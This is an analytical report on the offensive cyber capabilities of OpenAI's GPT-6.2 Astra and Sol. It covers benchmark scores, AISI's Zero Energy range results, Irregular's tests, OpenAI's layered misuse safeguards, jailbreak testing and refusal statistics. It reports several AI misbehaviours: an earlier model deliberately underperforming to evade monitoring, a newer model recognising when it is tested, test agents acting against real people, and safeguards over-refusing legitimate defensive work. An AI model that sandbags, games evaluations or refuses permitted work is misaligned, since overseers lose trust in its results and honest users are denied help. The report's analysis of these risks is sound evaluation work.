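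A model can also score below its ability. According to Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested. The GPT-6 Astra card describes experiments in which that model, under pressure to evade monitoring, deliberately underperformed without being detected. None of this shows that either model held back on a cyber test, but it does make a low score weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can underperform on purpose but cannot fake a working browser exploit.

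### What a success costs

OpenAI's scores do not include the token counts needed to calculate the dollar cost of a success. The relative cost for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can still be estimated, if one accepts the inferred 61% success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and assumes that both models use the same number of tokens per attempt. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Input and output prices fell by 20%, and the success rate rose from 39% to 61%, so the cost per success is 0.8 × 39/61, or about 0.51 times the old figure. For cached input, where the price fell by 60%, the multiplier is 0.26. A success on this test would then cost between about a quarter and a half of what it did in September, depending on how much of the work is rereading cached text.

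In the earlier example, an agent working through a large body of code cost $50 with GPT-6 Astra and $32 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If each such job were one attempt at an exploit, success rates of 39% and 61% would mean about $128 per success for the older model and $52 for the newer one. The token counts behind those prices are made up, and real exploit work could need far more or far fewer tokens. Still, the lower price and the higher success rate combine to reduce the cost per success by more than either does alone, which is easy to miss when OpenAI announces them as separate improvements.

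These are averages over the whole set of flaws. Exploiting a particular flaw might cost a few dollars, or the model might be unable to do it at any price. The averages also assume that the user has less restricted access at the standard price. OpenAI gives no dollar figure from an actual test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that the model's quickest successful run on AISI's simulated network cost $50.

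### What the tests leave out

The exploit benchmarks supply the target and the flaw, and the expert-led tests supplied the target and its source code. A real attacker usually has to choose a target, get a foothold in it and work out what software it runs, often without the source code. After the exploit works, they still have to find what they came for and get it out. A model could be excellent at finding and exploiting flaws but poor at the steps before and after, and OpenAI's benchmark scores would not reflect that weakness.

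The benchmarks also have no active defenders. On a well-run company network, failed attempts leave traces, and a security team that notices them can cut off access or change the system during the attack. A model that can try to exploit a flaw ten times in a benchmark, with no penalty beyond the tokens used, might get only three tries against a watchful defender. AISI's simulated network is closer to a full attack, but Thesis9 points out that it also had no security team watching.

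The benchmarks also don't involve live targets, because breaking into someone's systems without permission is a crime. The closest thing to a live result is the Hugging Face break-in, which used at least three previously unknown flaws across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI argues that ExploitGym and ExploitBench, among other measures, had already given good reason to expect that models with safeguards disabled could do this. Epoch AI made that argument after the break-in, and one incident is limited evidence, but the incident involved a real company's network and was consistent with the benchmark results.

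## What did outside testers find?

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy simulates a whole company network, so the models had to plan an attack and recover when a step failed. Exploit benchmarks barely test these skills. Irregular had already tested GPT-6 Astra against a wider set of targets, with more mixed results. No outside cyber test of GPT-6.2 Sol is known.

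### How AISI built the network

Zero Energy imitates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government body that advises on cyber defence, reviewed the design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling, in which designers list what an attacker might want and how they might try to get it, then check that a defence covers each case. The work took five months.

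In July, AISI described its earlier ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts had arranged into a chain of attack steps. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on the computers that run industrial equipment, although AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary IT part. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model had completed both.

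According to AISI's blog post on the new test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones in having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. The lack of a planted route matters more for interpreting the result. When builders plant a route, they make the test solvable, and a model can do well by recognising the kinds of weakness that test builders like to use. The builders of Zero Energy had tried to defend against the attacks they could foresee, so a model that got in had probably found something that they and their reviewers had missed, much as an attacker would have to do against a real company.

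With this design, a failure is hard to interpret because there may be no way in. But the two Astra models got in, so the task GPT-5.6 Sol failed was possible, at least for a stronger model.

Zero Energy also avoids most of the contamination that affects OpenAI's exploit tests. AISI had not used the range before, so the models had no published solutions to learn from.

The abstract of AISI's accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, describes the task as discovering and exploiting an attack path autonomously, but does not specify which system or data a model had to reach to succeed. Thesis9 gives no limit on time or tokens per run either, but AISI evidently set one, because it noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI allowed 100 million tokens on its earlier ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving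 when it reached that limit. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so no run can have lasted more than four days.

### The results

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would still leave a 92% success rate.

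GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in twenty. The larger uncertainty is that all the runs took place on one network. They are good evidence that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy, but weaker evidence about how many other well-defended networks it could break into. AISI would need to test the model on more networks to learn much more about that, because more runs on the same one would add little.

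The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed no runs, and GPT-6 Astra, which completed all of them, is probably less clear-cut than those results suggest. A network attack takes many steps, and a run counts as a success only if the model completes the attack. If an attack had ten steps and the model got one try at each, a model that succeeded at each step 80% of the time would complete about 11% of its runs, while one that succeeded 99% of the time would complete about 90%. Real attacks allow retries and alternative routes, so this example is only illustrative, but it shows how a moderate gain in reliability can take a model from failing almost every run to completing almost every run.

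AISI also noted that the two Astra models treated the network as an open problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and said it had not seen such behaviour in its ranges before. This is arguably more important than the scores, because a model that does research may succeed against a network that is defended against every known technique, where a model that can only apply those techniques will fail.

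Kovacs (2026) explains in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that AISI can no longer use success rate on Zero Energy alone to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, or either from future models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to remain a useful test for much longer. AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no evidence that progress is slowing.

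### Time and cost

The five hours in the title of Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. The median run took about three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that people spent on the range, but Thesis9 objects that those people were building the test rather than taking it. A comparison with people would require knowing how long human experts take to break into the finished network, which Thesis9 does not report.

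The fastest run matters if an attacker can run many copies at once. AISI evidently ran several in parallel, since 12 runs of these lengths would not fit into four days one after another. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, running 12 copies until the first got in, after a little over five hours, would cost about $700. An attacker could finish in a third of the median time for roughly four times the median cost. On a real network, though, 12 simultaneous intruders would be easier to notice than one.

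GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% below GPT-6 Astra's. If AISI calculated both costs from OpenAI's list prices, some of the drop came from cheaper tokens. The newer model used about as many tokens as the older one if nearly all the spending was on cached input, where the price fell by 60%, but about half as many if it was all on fresh input and output, where prices fell by 20%. The drop in median time from 42.6 to 15.4 hours is better evidence of a real improvement because prices can't affect it, though some of it could come from OpenAI serving the newer model faster.

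The costs also allow a rough estimate of the size of the runs. With the same mix of tokens as the code-reading agent in the earlier example, $168 would buy about 117 million tokens with GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 would buy about 190 million with GPT-6 Astra. Both exceed the 100 million AISI allowed on its earlier ranges, so AISI probably raised the limit for Zero Energy. That would make the comparison with Mythos Preview's April results less direct, because some of the progress since then could come from longer runs.

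### What the test conditions change

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for a test of capability, but it means the 12 out of 12 result is not an estimate of what an ordinary ChatGPT customer could achieve. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards.

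The result still matters outside OpenAI because it indicates how much help an attacker might get if the safeguards failed, and what other developers' models may soon do with weaker safeguards or none. Open-weight models are the obvious concern because anyone can download them and remove their protections. In July, AISI found that the gap between open-weight models and the best models had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. It cautioned that the smaller gap did not show whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in cyber ability.

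Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding to them. The test therefore gives no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice something wrong, and a model that works by trial and error probably generates a lot of suspicious activity. I expect the success rate would fall against a good team, but this test can't show by how much. The lack of defenders is more realistic for a small organisation with nobody on duty at night.

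The most awkward caveat is that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. So the test mostly measured what the models could do once they were partly inside, and it is much weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside.

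How much this matters depends on how hard the outer defences would have been to breach. Real attackers often get in without breaking any software, for instance by tricking an employee into giving up a password, and defenders commonly test their networks on the assumption that someone will, so the models skipped a step that an attacker might have managed by other means. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also suggest that the error did not make the range trivial, if that model had the same head start. Still, Zero Energy's main selling point was that nobody had planted a way in, and even an accidental opening weakens that claim.

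Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, so unlike any real attacker, they could not look up documentation or download tools. AISI had become stricter about internet access after agents in an earlier cyber test acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most work around the start of October.

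Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This could help or hinder a model, because a smaller network is quicker to explore but has fewer machines on which someone might have made a mistake, and no employees to deceive. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the models' abilities probably go further. That is a fair description of their skill at attacking this kind of network, but it fits attacks on live companies less well, because defenders could reduce the success rate below what AISI measured.

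### AISI's view of the Critical rating

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. It cited the second of the two conditions, which is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. In OpenAI's wording, the first condition, on zero-days, requires "hardened real-world critical systems", while the second mentions only "hardened targets", so a simulated network can count towards the second but not the first.

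AISI's conclusion is a little weaker than it sounds because the models started with extra access. An end-to-end attack would normally include getting in, and some of that work had been done for them. They still had to find and carry out a new way through a hardened network by themselves, and I think that mostly answers the concern for the rating, since the threshold doesn't specify where an attack begins. But the definition also refers to targets in the plural, and AISI tested only one.

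The next version of AISI's Zero Energy test will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, so AISI can score breaking in separately from moving around inside. If GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeds from outside, that would answer the main objection to the December result. Even if it fails, the December result will still be evidence about what happens after a break-in.

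AISI also expects to test other developers' models on the Zero Energy range. All three models tested so far are OpenAI's, so the results can't yet show whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors in cyber capability.

### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. The most realistic is FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* introduced it as the newest of the three and a major change from the others, because the model attacks real, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Like Zero Energy, FrontierCyber has no planted flaws or set route, but Zero Energy imitates a company instead of using real products.

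CyScenarioBench tests longer operations, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. The Atomic Challenges are shorter, well-defined tasks in three areas. One is evasion, which usually means getting past systems that detect or block attacks.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
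| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
| – Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

None of these figures concerns GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some challenges can be solved by exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistic set-up, but Irregular reports that the model also found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One affected a widely used database system, including its latest release at the time, and would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.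 Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the companies and projects responsible.

A third zero-day was in a common browser whose sandbox Irregular had turned off, so this flaw alone would not give an attacker control of an ordinary user's computer. OpenAI's own browser test is stronger evidence because GPT-6 Astra escaped the sandbox, although that evidence comes from the company selling the model.

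GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular assigned the levels by predicting how difficult each challenge would be, and its predictions were evidently not very accurate for these models. Human experts may find a target hard because it requires reading a lot of code, which a model does quickly. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra has reached a particular level of difficulty.

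Neither model solved an Elite challenge, which is presumably why Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular does not give the number of Elite challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges, at rates of 14% to 17% on the lower three levels. If those rates are shares of challenges solved, the three levels contain roughly 195 challenges or more, which leaves at most about 30 for Elite. Failing all 30 would be evidence of a low success rate, but it wouldn't rule out a model that could solve one in twenty.

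Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at finding flaws and at carrying an operation through, but its evasion score rose by only one point, to 52%. If the newer models are much better at getting in but not at staying hidden, then tests without defenders, such as Zero Energy, overstate how much more dangerous the models have become to a well-guarded company. Irregular did not measure evasion for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have improved.

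### Why the two testers' results differ

GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, but it failed most of Irregular's Medium and Hard challenges and all of the Elite ones. It also averaged only 59% on CyScenarioBench, which tests the same kind of long operation as AISI's range. It succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so most of its failures there came from inconsistency rather than a lack of skill.

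The targets probably explain part of the difference. A product such as a browser may have had years of attention from people paid to find its flaws. A company network combines many products and settings, and an attacker needs only one combination that the defenders got wrong. SpecterOps and AISI had five months to build their network, and the models had a head start, so the network may well have been easier to break than the best-defended single products.

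Time may also explain some of it. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took almost two days. Irregular doesn't report how long it let the model work on each challenge, and a shorter limit would have lowered the scores. Assuming the same price per token for both models, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which means the newer model used its tokens more efficiently.

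The two testers agree that GPT-6 Astra is a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol and could do real harm. Irregular judges that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". They disagree on whether the model can defeat hardened targets, and I would give more weight to AISI's result for networks and to Irregular's for individual products. Neither tester is wholly independent of OpenAI, since outside testers need the company's cooperation to test a model before its release or with its safeguards off.

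### The models with little outside evidence

The Zero Energy test is the only outside measurement of GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability known so far. The previous model also solved the test's range every time, so the test can show that the new model is faster and cheaper, but not how much better it is at finding a way in. Running FrontierCyber on GPT-6.2 Astra would be more informative, because GPT-6 Astra did not solve 140 of its 226 challenges.

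GPT-6.2 Sol has no known test results from AISI, Irregular, or any outside cyber tester named in the GPT-6.2 system card. An outside test would be useful because Sol has the same Critical rating as GPT-6.2 Astra.

One outside test of GPT-6 Cyber reportedly put it level with GPT-6 Astra. The tester's name and method could not be found, so the report deserves little weight. If the report is right, it would fit the idea that the extra training mainly made the model more willing to do security work and better at staying within limits, and that a general model with its safeguards off is about as skilled. OpenAI's own ExploitGym scores are modest evidence against this.

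## What protections against misuse apply by default?

GPT-6.2 gives ordinary customers far less help with hacking than it gave the UK government's AISI, which disabled the cyber safeguards for its tests. In the normal product, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses other AI systems to check conversations as they happen, sets stricter limits for accounts that look risky, and reviews suspicious accounts afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 launch, describes this approach as "defense in depth", meaning that an attack that gets past one protection should run into another.

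OpenAI described these layers in detail in September, in the GPT-6 Astra system card, and nearly all the available figures are for that model. The GPT-6.2 system card covers the same kinds of protection. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement in that card that both new models have its "strongest safeguards yet".

GPT-6.2 Sol gets stronger safeguards than GPT-6 Sol because of its Critical rating. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in September with a High rating, had the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol.

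### The attacks OpenAI planned for

OpenAI built its misuse safeguards to stop people from doing what the Critical definition describes. (Separate monitoring covers harmful acts that the model takes without anyone asking.) In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI lists three catastrophic scenarios:

- Someone develops a "wormable" exploit, one that can spread from machine to machine by itself, against a widely used system.
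- Someone disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.
- Someone breaks into international financial systems and causes billions of dollars in damage.

For each scenario, OpenAI assesses how much the model reduces the expertise, time, cost and effort that an attacker needs. It considers both smaller operations and well-funded groups. A capable model could make a bigger difference to a small criminal group than to a government hacking team, which may already have most of the necessary skills.

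The bank thief from the earlier example wants to read other people's statements, which is far less serious than any of these scenarios. The safeguards may still stop him, because they mostly respond to the kind of help a person asks for rather than how serious the crime is.

OpenAI assesses the risk of whole operations, because a user can combine steps that are each permissible into a harmful attack. The steps may be spread over several sessions, accounts or products. The threat model also includes people who keep trying after a refusal and attackers who take over an approved defender's account. OpenAI prioritizes jailbreaks that work on many different requests, but also tracks narrower ones that could enable an important step in a severe attack.

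### What the model itself refuses

OpenAI's policy is to prevent misuse while supporting defensive work. If a bank engineer with an ordinary account asks the model to find and fix a flaw in server software, the model should therefore generally help. If the engineer also asks for a working exploit to convince a sceptical manager, the exploit is riskier to provide because a thief could use it without changing it.

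As a first protection, OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests that the safety policy disallows, partly through simulated agent tasks based on real cybersecurity use. OpenAI uses simulations because an agent can do harm through its actions, for example by running harmful commands before declining the request in its final message.

To test these refusals, OpenAI had AI attackers write cyber prompts designed to jailbreak GPT models. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused.

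| Model | Attacks refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No published figure found | – |

The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with GPT-6 Astra. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that OpenAI used about 350 to 400 prompts, enough to rule out chance as the explanation. The choice of prompts probably explains some of the drop, though, because the attackers designed them to beat earlier models, as OpenAI acknowledges.

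A model could also do well on such a test by recognising attacks it saw in training, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. Refusing too many requests can raise a model's score too. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on this test, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

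A refusal rate of 91.5% would be poor protection by itself, because an attacker can try again. If each attack had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one disguised request will often refuse similar ones. OpenAI therefore ran a second test in which attackers could adapt over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. GPT-6 Astra also improved on earlier models in this test.

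These tests measured the model without the checks that the product adds. They are also deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often ordinary users get harmful help.

### Checks during the conversation

If the model writes the exploit, other systems may still block it. A fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation to see whether they concern cybersecurity or biology. When it flags something, a second model, trained to reason about safety, checks whether the response belongs to one of OpenAI's threat categories and blocks it if the category is high-risk. This lets OpenAI check every conversation but use the more careful model on only a fraction of them.

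For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while generating text. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses sending text to the user. A separate check then blocks the answer or lets it continue. This could catch a jailbreak that hides the purpose of a request behind innocent wording, because the model may still have to represent the harmful content internally to write it.

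OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ between models. Good results with one model therefore don't guarantee good results with the next, so the classifiers may be a weak point after several releases in quick succession, like this autumn's.

The real-time checks also restrict some work that the model would not refuse. OpenAI lists two cybersecurity examples for users without special access: using AI agents to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, and developing exploits that chain several flaws together. A model trained to refuse only clear misuse might help with either, since defenders do both.

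The checks probably do most of the blocking for this kind of dual-use work. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in August that approved defenders on the Daybreak Blue tier get general models "with system-level cyber guardrails removed". With that access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 90% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, compared with 5% with default access. If removing those guardrails was the only change, the model's own refusals would account for very little of the difference.

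OpenAI says that approved users still face monitoring and some blocks, so their safeguards are probably not removed entirely. Even so, the 91.5% refusal rate for jailbreaks measures only part of the protection, and perhaps not the part that determines what happens to the engineer's request.

OpenAI tested the real-time system on borderline cases from real use, examples from its investigations team, and synthetic conversations. OpenAI found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as it had with GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Astra is much better at writing exploits than GPT-5.5, so even if the monitor misses the same share of harmful answers, the ones it misses are more dangerous.

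### Flagged accounts and later review

OpenAI looks at an account's behaviour over time as well as at individual conversations. Checks on a single conversation may miss someone who rephrases a refused request, or who plans an attack by asking for one harmless-looking piece at a time.

OpenAI can switch the model to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it assesses as higher risk. It trained GPT-6 Astra with this setting, which disallows most of the dual-use help that the standard policy typically allows. For these users, it also gives its monitoring systems more context, so they can look for abuse that is not apparent from one exchange. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September post, lists better handling of context from across conversations among the improvements made since GPT-5.6.

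The same question can therefore get different answers on different accounts. That is sensible if the assessment is right, but if OpenAI wrongly flagged the bank's engineer, the stricter setting could also block routine security questions that the model would normally answer.

When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. Repeated attempts to build exploit chains or search for vulnerabilities at scale can count against an account even without clear evidence of malice. OpenAI may respond by adding monitoring, applying stricter blocks, or inviting the user to apply for approved access. It can also remove the account's access to the most advanced cyber capabilities or, in more serious cases, suspend or ban the account.

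This review lets OpenAI respond to the attacker who tries eight jailbreaks, even if the last one works, but it may come too late to prevent the harm. A ban stops further help from the model but doesn't recover an exploit the user has already saved. The pattern is also harder to see if an attacker spreads the work over many accounts, which is one reason the threat model includes that case.

Thousands of people may use a model through one company's API account. The company can tag its traffic with an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the entire service. OpenAI still describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag useful defensive work.

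### How the layers held up together

OpenAI also tested the full set of protections around GPT-6 Astra. It first tried jailbreaks reported against earlier systems, and none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, which the model could otherwise solve completely. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed. But searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them.

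One measured portion of this automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 23 years. This excludes the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI searched hard for jailbreaks, but we can't tell from this total how much computing an outsider would need, because OpenAI doesn't report how much each successful jailbreak took to find. Its testers also had an advantage because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

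Four private security-testing organisations also looked for jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them more access than ordinary customers have, including feedback on which stage had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which required it to unlock help that the policies are intended to block and leave the model skilled enough to do the work. The second requirement is sensible, because a jailbreak that gets the model to attempt an exploit but makes it worse at writing one is less dangerous. The testers may still have got some forbidden help through jailbreaks that did not meet the criteria.

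OpenAI doesn't expect to eliminate jailbreaks. It says some broadly reusable ones probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. That may be enough protection against a small criminal group. It is less reassuring against a well-resourced attacker, whom OpenAI also includes in its threat model, because one success could be worth a long search.

### The setback in GPT-6.2

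GPT-6.2 did not continue GPT-6 Astra's improvement. In the new system card, OpenAI disclosed regressions in jailbreak resistance and said it had then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly mitigated the problem, though he credited OpenAI for reporting it plainly.

We found no figures for how large the regressions were or how much the adjustment reversed them. GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks might be slightly or far below GPT-6 Astra's 91.5%. It is also unclear how much the regressions affected cybersecurity in particular.

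Tightening the refusal boundary compensates indirectly for weaker jailbreak resistance. The boundary determines which requests the model should refuse, while jailbreak resistance is its ability to keep refusing when someone disguises a request. With a stricter boundary, the model may refuse a dangerous request even when it is disguised as a borderline one, but it also refuses more honest borderline requests. Rojas reports that OpenAI attributed the tighter cyber safeguards at launch to the models' increased capability. The weaker jailbreak resistance would also have been a good reason for them.

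OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 has its strongest safeguards yet can still be true, because the statement covers the whole system, and better monitoring could make up for a model that is easier to trick. Without results for the whole system, outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring does so.

The best public evidence on how GPT-6.2 Astra's layers of protection work together comes from biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent biological-risk evaluator SecureBio, found that an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests in one test of hazardous agent tasks when OpenAI's biology classifiers were switched off. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request under the same conditions.

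SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions of the model on 6 November, and these now refused every request with the classifiers still off. In the versions with full production safeguards, system-level checks had blocked every request throughout.

The layered design worked in this case, but it also hid the fault. Anyone testing only the finished product would have seen a perfect score both before and after the fix. SecureBio found the problem because it could turn one layer off.

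This test shows how much a model's refusals can change from one version to the next. It measured ordinary refusals in biology, so it doesn't show how large the jailbreak regressions were or whether cyber refusals ever failed in the same way. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals remain important because attackers may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may disable the classifiers for trusted users. The same argument applies in cybersecurity, where approved defenders work with fewer system-level checks.

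### What the safeguards cost honest defenders

Many security professionals object that broad refusals hurt people who follow the rules. An attacker can lie about their purpose, look for a jailbreak or use another model, while an engineer at a bank who gets a refusal has to do the work by hand. OpenAI's own data strongly support this objection.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks chosen to check whether safeguards interfere with useful defensive work. The table shows how often the models completed two kinds of task, both by default and with Daybreak Blue.

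| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-6 Astra, default | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real | 5% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming, a simulated attack to test defences | 8% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

GPT-6 Astra could complete 92% of the exploit tasks, but its safeguards let ordinary users complete only 2.4%. Since OpenAI presents these tasks as defensive work, most of the difference is legitimate work that the safeguards block. Safeguards already blocked a lot of legitimate work with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem did not start with the Critical rating.

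The default model is more useful for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities, though it doesn't complete all of these tasks either. Daybreak Blue raised completion to 100% for both models, which means the default safeguards had been blocking some of this work. An engineer with an ordinary account can therefore often fix a flaw with the model's help, but will usually have to prove by other means that the flaw was exploitable. That proof matters because a company with hundreds of reported flaws has to decide which to fix first.

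Whether the restriction is justified depends on how much harm an exploit could do if misused. Suppose one in 200 people who ask for an exploit intends to misuse it. A blanket refusal then turns away 199 honest people to stop one attacker. That may well be justified if the exploit could spread through millions of computers, but it seems much harder to justify for a minor flaw in a program that few people use.

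Refusing requests is also less worthwhile if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, such as from open-weight models, which have been catching up. A refusal that prevents an attack today might only inconvenience defenders a year from now. For now, the most capable models can do things weaker ones can't, so there is still a reasonable case for restricting the most dangerous help.

OpenAI accepts much of the criticism. In *Path to Astra*, it said it expected the model's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It warned that the checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Its main response is to offer verified defenders a less restricted service. This helps those who qualify and get access, but not a developer who needs to run a single exploit test the same day.

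We found no comparable completion rates for GPT-6.2. OpenAI tightened the safeguards again for that release, but the older model's default completion rate for demonstration exploits was already only 2.4%, so it could not fall much further. Any noticeable effect of the new restrictions is more likely to be on work the older model still did by default, such as searching for vulnerabilities.

An outside test in biology gives some idea of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, SecureBio found that the model with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, which means nearly five times as many mistaken refusals. The increase could easily be larger in cybersecurity, because so many legitimate requests look like attacks.

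### Getting the capability without the safeguards

All these protections depend on people using the model through OpenAI. Someone who stole the model's weights and had enough computing power could run it themselves without classifiers, account reviews or bans, and could train it further to remove its refusals. They would then have something close to the model that AISI tested with the safeguards off.

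OpenAI limits who can access the weights and encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the model. It also restricts what data can leave its networks and watches for signs that someone is copying the weights out. An insider-risk programme covers employees and others who already have access. OpenAI has also strengthened the isolation between systems used for research, so that an attacker who breaks into one should not be able to reach the internet or other internal networks from it.

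These measures are sensible, but the card's section on them includes no results showing how well they would withstand a capable attacker. The Hugging Face incident gives some reason for caution because it showed that OpenAI's internal barriers could fail, although there is no indication that it exposed any weights.

Distillation is a slower way to copy a model's abilities. A developer sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model learns to imitate the original's abilities without copying its weights. It may not learn the original's refusals, and OpenAI's monitors don't apply to it.

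OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, and the system card has a section on them. Mowshowitz welcomed the change and hoped OpenAI was working with Anthropic on the problem. Cooperation would help, because a developer who loses access to one company's model can turn to another's. No figures were found on how well the new measures work.

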